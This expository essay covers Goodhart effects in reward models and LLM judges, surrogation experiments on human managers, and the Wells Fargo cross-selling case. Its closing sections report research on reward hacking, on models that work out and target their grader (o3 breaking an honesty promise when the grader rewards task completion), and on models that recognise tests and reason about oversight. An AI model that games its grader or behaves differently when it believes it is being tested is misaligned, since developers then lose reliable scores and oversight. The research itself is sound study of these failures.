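An imperfect proxy need not cause a decline. Suppose that the score equals true value plus independent random noise, and that both follow normal distributions centred on 0. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true value of an output is then

score × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

If the noise varies as much as the true value, each extra point of score brings, on average, half a point of quality. Quality therefore rises less than the score, an effect known as regressional Goodhart, but harder selection still helps. This effect alone can't explain why gold scores fell in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization". The paper attributes the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the link between score and quality weakens for outputs unlike those in the training data. For instance, longer answers may always be better within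 the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length and still favours it when answers are far too long.

In best-of-n selection, the effect of a larger n on quality depends on the average true value of the outputs at each score. If this average never falls as the score rises, a larger n cannot lower expected quality, because it only shifts the choice towards higher scores. If the average drops at the top of the range, quality will fall once n is large enough to reach those scores. In the exploit example, the average equals the score for ordinary outputs, then drops to −2 at a score of 5. If the exploits had been worth 4, the reward model would still have overrated them, but quality would have kept rising with n.

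A proxy's correlation with its target over ordinary outputs is weak evidence about whether this condition holds, since correlation depends mostly on the middle of the range. The size of the proxy's errors isn't enough to tell either. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still picks the best output.

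Wahi also describes a 2025 analysis of best-of-n selection by Khalaf and colleagues, who found four patterns. Quality may improve steadily, peak and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. Quality can also stay flat while the score climbs, as in one production system that Wahi reports on. A change to a prompt raised the rate at which an automatic judge approved the system's stated reasons from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary.

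### Why more data of the same kind may not help

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, which changes the answers that the reward model has to score. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses overoptimisation as a case of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

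The argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Fitting the model therefore means accepting errors somewhere, and the standard method accepts them on answers the starting policy seldom produces. Similarly, a straight line fitted to the left end of a curve fits the right end poorly, and measuring more points on the left will not improve the fit on the right. Even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers would give only the reward model that is best for those answers. After the first training step, a different setting of the same network would typically score the current policy's answers more accurately.

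The remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose needs no new labels. They refit the reward model on the old comparisons, but give each one a weight:

w = (probability of both answers under the current policy) / (probability of both answers under the starting policy).

If training has made each of two answers ten times more probable, their comparison counts a hundred times as much. The refitted model is more accurate on the kind of answers the policy now produces. In summarisation and chatbot tests, policies trained this way did better than those trained by standard RLHF.

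When a few comparisons carry very large weights, the reward model's fit depends on very little data, and the proven bound on its error grows with the largest weight. Refitting after every policy update would take too much computing, so the researchers refit only at intervals. Reweighting also can't supply information that the old comparisons lack. If no labeler compared an exploit with anything, no weighting will expose it, but collecting new judgments of the current policy's answers might.

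Distance from the starting policy only partly explains the failure. In the exploit example, the starting policy already writes the exploits, and selection just makes them common. Wahi makes the general point that a small change in behaviour can be harmful if it concentrates on an error close to the starting point, while a large change can be harmless if the scores stay accurate along the way.

More data can help when labelers have seen too few answers, but the returns diminish quickly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a much larger gold model (70 billion parameters) and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm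 of the number of comparisons, which increases only 1.4-fold between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noisy labels and the smallest proxy, the plain logarithm fitted marginally better, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth was very slow under either formula.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how far to optimise. The divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less misses possible improvement, and allowing more risks overoptimisation. In best-of-n selection, divergence grows with log n, so n can increase roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. They have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or a trained policy.

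Their proof contains another case in which optimisation does no harm, where the proxy gives each answer its expected true value given all the comparisons collected. An answer that nobody has compared gets an average score, however impressive it looks. Under the proof's assumptions, a policy's average score equals its average true value, so a policy chosen for a higher score is also better. Ordinary reward models lack this guarantee because they extrapolate to unfamiliar answers and may score them far too high.

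### Good agreement overall, poor choices within a prompt

A proxy can also perform poorly under light optimisation, such as choosing among only four answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 as an LLM judge, a language model that grades the outputs of other models. The judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data. The correlation over all answers was 0.47, which many teams would consider good enough to use the judge. But choosing the answer the judge scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought over random choice (a share Landesberg calls the recovery rate). The judge picked the best answer 31.6 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for random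 guessing.

The overall correlation of 0.47 is misleading because it combines agreement between prompts with agreement within them. Some prompts get poor answers from every model, and a judge that gives all those answers low scores will agree with the reference scores even if it can't identify the best of the four answers to each prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Selection depends entirely on agreement within prompts, which these figures imply contributed just 0.06 of the overall 0.47.

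The within-prompt correlation also predicts the recovery rate. Suppose that the quality of answers to one prompt follows a standard normal distribution, and that the judge's score is

S = ρ × quality + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where the noise is also standard normal. The scores then have a standard normal distribution too, and their correlation with quality is ρ. An answer with score S has an expected quality of ρS. The highest of four scores is 1.03 on average, so the chosen answer has an expected quality of 1.03ρ. Perfect selection would give 1.03. The ratio is ρ, and it stays the same for any number of answers. A within-prompt correlation of 0.27 therefore predicts a recovery rate of 27 percent, compared with the 21 percent observed.

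Ties explain at least part of the difference. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores. It scored both answers the same in 67 percent of pairs from the same prompt, and for 99 percent of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. If a judge gives three answers 90 and the fourth 60, it may have correctly identified the worst answer, which raises the correlation, but the choice among the other three is random. Landesberg gives a case where the four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four tie, a random choice is worth 0.74 on average, only slightly more than the weaker answers.

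The judge could often tell tied answers apart when it compared them directly. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 59.8 to 3.9 percent and raised recovery from 21.1 to 61.2 percent, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflated both recovery figures. Direct comparison is not a dependable remedy, because it did worse than separate scoring in smaller tests that used four answers and all six pairings. Recovery was 12 percent with direct comparison and 26 percent with separate scoring for GPT-4.1-mini, and 69 and 80 percent for GPT-5.

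Ties may also be a problem in other uses of LLM judges. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) gave judges two versions of a research agent's work, one with a planted failure, and counted a success only if the judge scored the version without the failure strictly higher. No judge reached 55 percent overall on reasoning, tool use or report quality, and some were below 5 percent. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, so rates below 5 percent suggest that those judges mostly gave both versions the same score.

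Stronger judges did better in Landesberg's study. In a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69 percent. For all five judges in that sample, the recovery rate was within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, which supports the simple formula. However, the reference scores are themselves a proxy for quality, and the main test compared answers from different models and system prompts. When Landesberg drew all four answers from the same model, as a company using best-of-n selection would, recovery was 2.2 percent, though that trial covered only 24 prompts.

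The chosen answers were still better than random ones, so none of this is overoptimisation, but it does show how a test can measure the wrong ability. When Landesberg added deliberately bad answers to the main test, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among similar answers. Recalibrating the five judges' scores to match the reference scale raised their overall correlations by about 23 percent on average but left recovery almost unchanged. This kind of recalibration keeps answers in the same order, so it can't change which one scores highest unless there are ties.

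### A correction that worked only on the audit data

Developers who find a bias in a reward model often try to remove it, and must then decide how to test the repair. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined corrections for the common bias towards long answers. One published method estimates how the score rises with length across a collection of answers and subtracts that trend. Applying it to five reward models reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length on the AlpacaEval prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, so the bias appeared almost gone.

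They then used the corrected scores for best-of-n selection, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models now favoured short answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. On mathematics problems, all five models favoured long answers after the correction, the four newer ones more strongly than before.

As in the best-of-4 study, the overall correlation combined differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. If prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high scores, this can cancel out a preference for short answers to any given prompt and leave an overall correlation near zero. The effect on quality was less consistent. On AlpacaEval, answers got worse with two of the reward models and better with two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points with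 one reward model.

Another method did much better. It estimates the bias by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt, which is also the comparison used to select an answer. On AlpacaEval, it brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four of them.

Removing one bias may strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model by reinforcement learning and deducted points for every token it wrote. With the heaviest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170 on average and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. But accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56 to 41 percent, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 percent. Training without the penalty caused neither change. The researchers' explanation, which they did not test directly, is that reward models tend to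 score confident answers highly and a length penalty discourages hedging. The result comes from a single reward model and training dataset, with four runs at each setting.

They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of audit answers can certify such a correction, even if the auditor knows the true value of every answer in the set. Their proof uses four cases in which the reward model, the correction and the audit data are identical and only the starting policy differs. After optimisation, the correction improves true quality in some cases and reduces it in others, and in some it also shifts the policy towards another bias. Because the audit data are the same in all four cases, an auditor cannot use them to predict which of these will happen.

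An auditor can tell the cases apart by adding answers from the optimised policies, provided they also measure the other biases that might have grown. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting biases in preference learning, at least twelve measured quality after optimisation and reported an improvement, but none also reported the changes in other biases needed to show that the correction removed one bias without strengthening another.

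## How people come to treat a measure as the goal

A test on optimised outputs helps only if someone runs it and acts on the result. Management accounting researchers have run experiments on surrogation, their counterpart to Mäki's substitute use, to find out why people stop considering what a measure stands for. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012), a study of how pay affects managers' decisions, introduced the term.

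Surrogation differs from gaming in what the person believes. The car salesman who asked for 10s was gaming the survey if he knew that a 10 need not mean a satisfied customer. A salesman who had surrogated might ask for the same 10 but believe that getting it meant he had served the customer well. An observer could not tell the two apart while the bonus lasted. If the company dropped the bonus, the salesman who was gaming the survey would have no reason to keep asking, but the one who had surrogated might continue. Experimenters use this difference to distinguish mistaken belief from self-interest.

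### Experiments on pay

In two experiments by Choi and colleagues, participants whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim were more prone to treat the measure as the aim itself than those whose pay depended on several measures. The tendency persisted when the researchers removed the incentive, and also when they changed the pay so that pursuing the measure meant earning less. Participants who were only gaming the measure for money would have stopped in either case.

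*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) reports an experiment that is harder to interpret because it lacked such controls. Akinyele recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each played the manager of a city water plant and chose one of nine treatment plans. All nine met the safety standard, but they saved money in ways that could lower water quality and harm very old, very young or sick residents. About half the participants received a fixed $5 on top of their participation fee, and the others received a bonus equal to 20 percent of the savings, converted from an experimental currency.

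On the scale of nine plans, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the bonus, a gap of about one standard deviation. Akinyele interprets this as surrogation. But the bonus rose with the savings, so a participant who fully understood the risk to residents but wanted the money would have made the same choice.

Akinyele also told half the participants that the city council was rigid and wanted savings regardless of warnings, and told the other half that it was flexible and considered warnings. The averages were 6.03 and 5.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 40 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about 1.5 points.

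### Bets on chess games

Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* describes a 2019 experiment in which Jeremiah Bentley kept observing people after their incentive had ended. He used chess because it has both a simple measure of who is winning and a better one. The simple measure, material count, is based on which pieces each side has left, but not on where they stand. The better measure, a chess program's score, accounts for both.

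In each phase of the experiment, experienced players studied ten boards and their material counts, then bet on whether white or black would win. In one game the program's score was 4.34 and the material count was 4. In another the score was 4.36 but the material count was 0, because the advantage came from position. A good player should bet about the same amount on both. Bentley therefore measured bias as the average bet on games with a material advantage minus the average bet on games with a positional advantage.

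The players first bet for themselves. They then bet on behalf of a boss, who divided a bonus among four of them after seeing their bets and the material counts, but not the boards or the results. Finally, they bet for themselves again. Everyone wrote a few sentences explaining each bet, but only one group knew the boss would read the explanations.

When the boss would not see their explanations, players betting for the boss began to favour material. This is understandable, since a bet based on position would have looked foolish to a boss who saw only the material count. But these players still favoured material in the last phase, when they had no boss to impress and the bias could only cost them money. Players whose explanations the boss read kept betting as they had at the start.

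Bentley takes the lasting bias as evidence that the first group had come to believe in the measure, but habit might produce the same pattern over so few games. The players' protection came from knowing that the person who set the bonus would read their explanation and could give credit for a sound bet that looked bad on the measure. Writing the explanation was not enough, since both groups did that. Experience with the game didn't protect players either.

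*Let Me Explain!* recommends such written explanations, which it calls narrative reporting, especially when an organisation introduces a new measure. They take time to write and read, so it also suggests using them for a limited period where continuous reporting would take too much of it.

### Attribute substitution or cognitive dissonance

Choi and colleagues explain surrogation by attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. A person who faces a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. This happens when the quality being judged is hard to assess, a related quality comes easily to mind, and the person does not consciously reject the substitution. For example, customer satisfaction is hard to observe, but the survey score appears in every monthly report.

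On this account, surrogation does not require an incentive, and later work supports that. In 2021, Paul Black, Bill Tayler and two colleagues reported that giving managers a measure was enough to produce surrogation, even when the managers were told it would count the same as other measures towards their pay. *Making your numbers*, an article in the consultancy Roland Berger's magazine, also reports that people focus on a number once they know someone is collecting it. If so, removing a score from a bonus formula would not be enough to stop people from treating it as the goal.

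Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, scanned people's brains while they considered measures and strategic objectives. The differences in brain activity between the two resembled those between concrete and abstract words. Greater brain activity and longer response times were associated with less surrogation (treating the measure as the goal). This fits the idea that resisting surrogation takes effort, but we can't conclude from a correlation that making people think longer would help.

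Bentley's explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs. A chess player who bets on material to please a boss, but believes position matters just as much, can relieve the discomfort by deciding that material matters more. On this account, the distorted decision leads to the change in belief. Bentley found that distorted decisions partly explained the change in beliefs, and that the effect was larger in people with a strong preference for consistency.

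Both processes may well occur, since dissonance can't explain surrogation in people who have no reason to distort their decisions, such as Black and Tayler's managers, and attribute substitution doesn't predict that a preference for consistency should matter. If dissonance is a cause, an organisation should act before people have spent months making decisions they would not otherwise defend, because removing the incentive afterwards may leave the belief in place.

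Neither explanation fully accounts for a result in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013). Managers who chose the company's strategy surrogated less, but deliberating about the strategy without choosing it had no detectable benefit, which surprised the researchers. If surrogation happened only because the strategy was less vivid than the measure, deliberation should have helped too. Perhaps people who have made a choice feel committed to it and want to be consistent, so they focus on the strategy instead of the measure, but the experiment did not establish this.

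### Wells Fargo's cross-selling

In 2019, Tayler and Michael Harris presented the American bank Wells Fargo as a case of surrogation, in which a sales measure replaced a strategy of building long-term relationships. The bank's stated aim was to sell existing customers more products that they wanted, needed and would use. Its proxy was the cross-sell metric, the number of accounts and products per household. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, Wells Fargo published this metric from at least 2000 until 2016 and told investors that growth in it proved the strategy was working. That growth also affected some executives' pay.

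The leaders of Wells Fargo's retail division raised sales goals nearly every year through 2013. By about 2010, people in various parts of the division thought the goals were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted. Employees forged signatures, opened accounts without consent and moved customers' money into them so that the accounts would count as sales. Between 2002 and 2016, the bank opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products. It agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020).

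Much of this was gaming, and people at the bank called it that. An employee who forges a signature knows that the customer did not ask for the account. The division's senior leaders also knew a good deal, because internal investigators had warned them for years and regional executives had complained that the goals encouraged the sale of worthless duplicate products. In 2013 the metric grew by 0.11 products per household. The Department of Justice attributes 0.04 of that growth to a type of account the bank had just begun to count, and the rest to accounts and products that had been inactive for at least a year.

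The leaders later developed an alternative called "active cross-sell", which counted only products that customers had used. They knew that up to 10 percent of the accounts in the published metric had gone unused for 12 months. They considered giving investors the new figure but never did, partly because it would have raised questions about past sales practices. People who withhold a better measure for that reason understand how the old one differs from the target.

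The chief executive is a more plausible example of surrogation. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, found that he relied on decades of success with cross-selling and on favourable customer surveys, and was slow to question the sales model. The surveys were unreliable because some employees had altered customers' contact details so the surveys wouldn't reach them. But the directors also describe him as an optimist who admired the head of the retail division and had long championed its methods. Any of these could explain his inaction, even if he never confused the metric with the customers' interests.

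The case therefore cannot prove surrogation, which is a claim about what people believed. It also lacks a comparison, such as a similar bank with the same sales pressure but without the metric. Employees who broke the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses, so the metric may have mattered mainly because managers used it to justify that pressure.

The case does show that a measure can replace its target even when the people in charge know the difference. Evidence about the target reached the division's leaders, and they kept the sales model. The bank's own records held more evidence. The share of new checking and savings accounts where customers deposited more than a trivial amount fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, then rose to more than 95 percent by 2016 as the bank gave more attention to sales practices. The earlier fall was large enough to be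 worth investigating, though customers may leave an account empty for many reasons.

### Surrogation by design

Some executives encourage surrogation deliberately. In a field study of 27 executives and mid-level managers, Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton found that executives designed dashboards, screens showing a set of key measures, to make the managers below them treat the measures as the strategy. Those managers thought the measures matched the strategy and the dashboards improved both their own performance and the organisation's. The quality of the dashboard helped explain the link between these two beliefs. A later study of dashboard use had similar results.

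Treating a measure as the goal can be a sensible division of labour. A manager who reconsiders the company's strategy before every decision will get less done, and executives can think about strategy for everyone when they choose the measures. Training and evaluation teams in an AI company can divide their work in the same way.

The evidence of a benefit is weak, however, because it consists of the managers' own impressions of performance. Someone who equates a measure with the goal will probably think things are going well whenever the measure rises. The arrangement also depends on the people at the top continuing to check. At Wells Fargo, senior leaders in the retail division received the warnings and played them down when reporting to the board.

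### Reasons for not checking an AI system's scores

The conditions for attribute substitution are common in AI development. Engineers can't easily observe whether an answer served the user, but the reward model scores every answer during training. They may also use a reward model that another team built for a target they didn't help choose, which makes them more like the managers in the 2013 experiment who did not choose the strategy. Tracking several scores gives a team some of the protection that Choi and colleagues found in multiple measures, but the team may lose that protection if it adds the scores up and looks only at the total.

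AI researchers might resist surrogation better than managers do, since many of them study how proxies fail. But the chess players are a reason for caution, because experienced players presumably know that material is only part of a position.

Developers can also have ordinary reasons for not checking, which don't require anyone to confuse the score with the goal:

- **Cost.** A team with a fixed budget may pay for one human comparison at the start and rely on the cheap scores afterwards.
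- **Delay.** Some outcomes, such as the long-term effects of medical advice, arrive too late to guide the next training run.
- **Awkward results.** If people prefer the old model but the scores favour the new one, someone has to decide which to believe and perhaps postpone a launch. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in 2025 even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.
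- **Divided work.** The training team may assume that the evaluators would stop a bad release, while the evaluators assume that their job is only to report. At Wells Fargo, the directors found, central control departments deferred to the business divisions and handled problems one at a time, so they missed chances to see how large the problem was.

The remedy depends on why people stopped checking the target. Written explanations might help engineers who have started to believe in a score. Cheaper checks would help a team that can't afford human judgments, unless its managers would ignore the results.

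### How often researchers and developers check

The best direct evidence comes from published research that uses LLM judges. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,334 papers on the most common tasks in open-ended text generation, such as dialogue, translation and summarisation, selected from 14,171 papers from four major language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1 percent of the selected papers used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46 percent did in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51 to 43 percent over the period, and only 16 percent of the 2025 papers explicitly validated an LLM judge against human evaluation.

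If all these figures are shares of the year's papers, about a third of the 2025 papers that used an LLM judge validated it. Some of the others may have relied on an earlier paper's validation of the same judge, which can be reasonable if the task is also the same. Researchers also neglected human evaluation before LLM judges existed. Even at 51 percent, nearly half of the papers had no human evaluation, and about 95 percent used automatic metrics such as BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a text shares with a reference text.

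Yang and colleagues also see signs that LLM judges are replacing people. In question answering, human evaluation fell sharply as the use of LLM judges grew, while in dialogue and summarisation it fell only slightly. The team used language models to extract these facts from the papers, then had people check samples. The human annotators agreed with the model about whether a paper validated its judge in 88.9 percent of 90 papers. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors on that scale are unlikely to change the overall pattern.

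*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes how researchers can stop checking an LLM judge after a good result. Researchers commonly collect expert ratings on whatever sample is convenient and measure how well the judge agrees with the experts. If agreement passes a chosen threshold, they use the judge alone from then on. Even high agreement doesn't show that the judge and the experts are rating the same quality, and according to the paper, researchers have very little guidance on how much human review to keep.

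Evidence from companies suggests the opposite. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports a survey in which 74 percent of respondents who build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) had people verify the outputs, 52 percent used an LLM judge, and 39 percent did both. If the 39 percent is also a share of all respondents, about a quarter of those who used a judge had no human verification. In the paper's case studies, every team that used an LLM judge also had people review outputs. They sent cases where the judge had low confidence to experts, and some also checked a random sample of the high-confidence ones.

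*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) likewise found that practitioners who build products on language models wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on human judgment. This included expert assessment, user feedback, and the developers' own intuition, which is a much weaker check. Earlier research had found practitioners confusing the qualities they wanted with the metrics for them, which comes close to direct evidence of surrogation. The teams in the newer study were working to separate the two. One participant found LLM evaluation most useful when it gave examples of what was weak instead of a numerical score. This preference resembles Bentley's case for written explanations.

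The surveys and the count of papers show whether people check, but not why they stop. The claim that AI developers surrogate therefore rests mainly on analogy with managers and chess players. Researchers could test it directly by adapting Bentley's design. Engineers would choose the better of two models for themselves, then for a supervisor who sees only reward-model scores, and then for themselves again. If they still favoured the higher-scoring model in the last round, even when its answers were visibly worse, surrogation would be a likely explanation.

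## How a trained model can come to aim at its grader

A person who stops checking a measure against its target could have continued. Wells Fargo's executives, for example, had complaints, deposit records and investigators' reports to compare with the cross-sell metric. A policy in training has no such evidence unless a developer supplies it, so neglect must mean something different for a trained system. We can still use the test of whether evidence about the target would change decisions. By this test, a policy checks its proxy if such evidence changes its behaviour when the target and the score favour different actions.

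A policy can lack this sensitivity in three ways:

- Its training never supplied evidence about the target, so it had no check to lose.
- It learned features of answers that raise the score, such as length, with no notion that anything is scoring them.
- It represents its grader, meaning the reward model, LLM judge or set of software tests that assigns the score, and works out what will satisfy it.

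Missing evidence is a property of the training procedure, so it can accompany either learned features or a model's representation of its grader. Any of the three can lead to poor answers with high scores, but the remedies differ.

### Training without evidence about the target

In REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the average change to the policy's parameters is proportional to the average, over the answers it writes, of

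r(y) × ∇ log π(y).

Here r(y) is the score of answer y, π(y) is the probability of that answer under the policy, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in parameters that would make the answer more probable. The answer's true value does not appear in the formula, so two developers who train the same model with the same scores and the same random numbers will end up with identical policies, even if they want opposite things from it.

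A developer can therefore detect this condition by reading the training code, without observing the policy. The condition holds if different facts about the target would not change any number the algorithm uses. It held in InstructGPT's last stage, which used no human labels.

The policy may still contain a good deal of knowledge about the target. Before this stage, a language model learns from text about law, honesty and what people usually want, and it may go on giving good answers as long as the scores don't favour anything else. But if its answers get worse while the scores stay high, the training won't correct them.

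### Features that raise the score

A policy that has learned to produce a feature keeps producing it where it no longer serves the target, and new information about what the grader rewards makes no difference. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known examples. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right. A pneumonia classifier learned to identify which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of detecting signs of the disease. Both systems did well on their training data.

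Descriptions of such failures can make it sound as if the system understood more than it did. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success", but an agent can behave that way without any concept of reward. Wahi points out that keeping only high-scoring outputs, as in best-of-n selection, can be enough to exploit an evaluator's weakness.

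Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately produced a failure of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward was a hand-written formula, not a learned reward model. It weighted the number of citations at 1.0, legal jargon at 0.7 and length at 0.3, each measured relative to the untrained model's answers. They recorded whether answers were correct but did not use this in training.

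The average score rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. On 320 test questions, the average response grew from 107 to 193 words, and citations per response rose from 0.06 to 0.61. Accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 percent.

Missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses with a readable answer dropped from 90.0 to 10.9 percent. The formula rewarded length up to about 308 words, more than the 256-token cap allowed. The model's responses filled the available space, and the cap may have cut off the last line. Sahoo and Shenk can't rule out that the model also learned to avoid committing itself. A test with a higher cap would help settle this. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.6 percent before training, but it gave only about 35 answers, too few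 to show whether its legal ability had changed.

Even the researchers' measure of the target fell by only about 0.07 after training, while accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. The measure gave 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so leaving a question unanswered scored the same, on average, as a guess with a 50% chance of being right. The test results imply an average score of 0.900 × (0.556 − 0.444), or about 0.10, before training and 0.109 × (0.657 − 0.343), or about 0.03, afterwards.

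Sahoo and Shenk also designed a diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, to measure how lawyerly a response looks regardless of whether it is correct. On a separate set of only 84 questions, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 before training. Afterwards, almost all the scores were near 0.99 and almost all the responses were wrong or had no answer, so the diagnostic could no longer separate good responses from bad.

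They describe the diagnostic as gamed along with the proxy, although training never rewarded it. The diagnostic used the same three features as the reward formula and in practice depended almost entirely on length. A second diagnostic, which checked citations, was independent of the formula but too weak. It required only that each party's name have at least three characters, so all 12 case names it found in the 84 responses passed.

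The study used one model, one random seed and one set of weights, so it can't show how often learned reward models fail this way. Its broader lesson is that a diagnostic relying on the features that training rewards is likely to stop working just when a developer needs it.

### Working out what the grader rewards

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a reward-seeker and a model that serves its developers behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. Describing a conflict between the grader and the developers in the prompt is an unreliable way to tell the two apart, because the model may treat the conflict as a test.

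The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world where the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They generated a second collection with the two preferences swapped.
3. They trained one copy of the model on each collection. The documents described only what the authorities wanted, not how AI models behave, so there was no behaviour to imitate.
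4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour.

The method needs a second authority because a model that reads only about the grader's preferences may infer that users share them, and adopt them to serve users. To test the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority for all three on short programming tasks.

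They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and finishing a coding task. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if its documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9 percent if they said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The odds of breaking the promise therefore differed 68-fold between the two conditions for the late version and twofold for the early one.

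Neutral choices of programming style showed a similar trend. The grader's influence grew over the training run, while results for conflicts between other authorities stayed flat or changed much less. This is good evidence that training increased sensitivity to the grader in particular. But it covers only coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some than in others. The versions tested were also not the o3 that OpenAI released.

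An Anthropic team has also deliberately built a model that aims at its grader, by teaching it about errors that reward models make and training it to exploit some of them. The model then exploited other errors that training had never rewarded, which learning only the rewarded features would not explain. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public replication for testing methods of detecting hidden objectives.

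If a model has learned a feature instead of the target, developers can add training examples where the two don't occur together. For example, they could have placed the coin somewhere other than on the right. A reward-seeker may score just as well on the new examples by predicting what the grader will reward, in which case training won't penalise it. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect reward-seeking to be harder to remove.

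### How often models reason about grading

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario a model is working on. They call this metagaming, after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose a move in it. The table shows their figures alongside several from Højmark and colleagues.

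| Where researchers looked | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment tests of o3, from early to late in reinforcement learning | Written reasoning that it was in an alignment test | 2% rising to 20.6% |
| Versions of o3, in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking | Written reasoning about the grader | 30–32% |
| The same tests | Final actions aimed at the grader | 39–42% |
| Sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 | Internal signs of grader awareness that the model did not put into words | About 5% |
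| OpenAI staff's use of Codex, a coding agent | Confirmed metagaming | About 0.01% of conversations |
| Public use of ChatGPT | Confirmed metagaming | About 0.03% of the model's turns |

The rates differ so much mainly because they were measured in different settings. The highest come from tests that researchers built to bring out this reasoning, while the Codex and ChatGPT figures come from ordinary use and include only cases that reviewers confirmed by hand. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so developers' tests may measure only how models behave in tests.

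In one test, metagaming became more common in o3 while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase. Metagaming also does not always lead to bad behaviour. In another test it increased, but the rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change.

The later training that turned o3 into a product affected metagaming unevenly. The rate fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent in a test about falsifying records, but only from 62.1 to 58.3 percent in an impossible coding task, and it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent in a third test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model stopped reasoning about oversight in the first test or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

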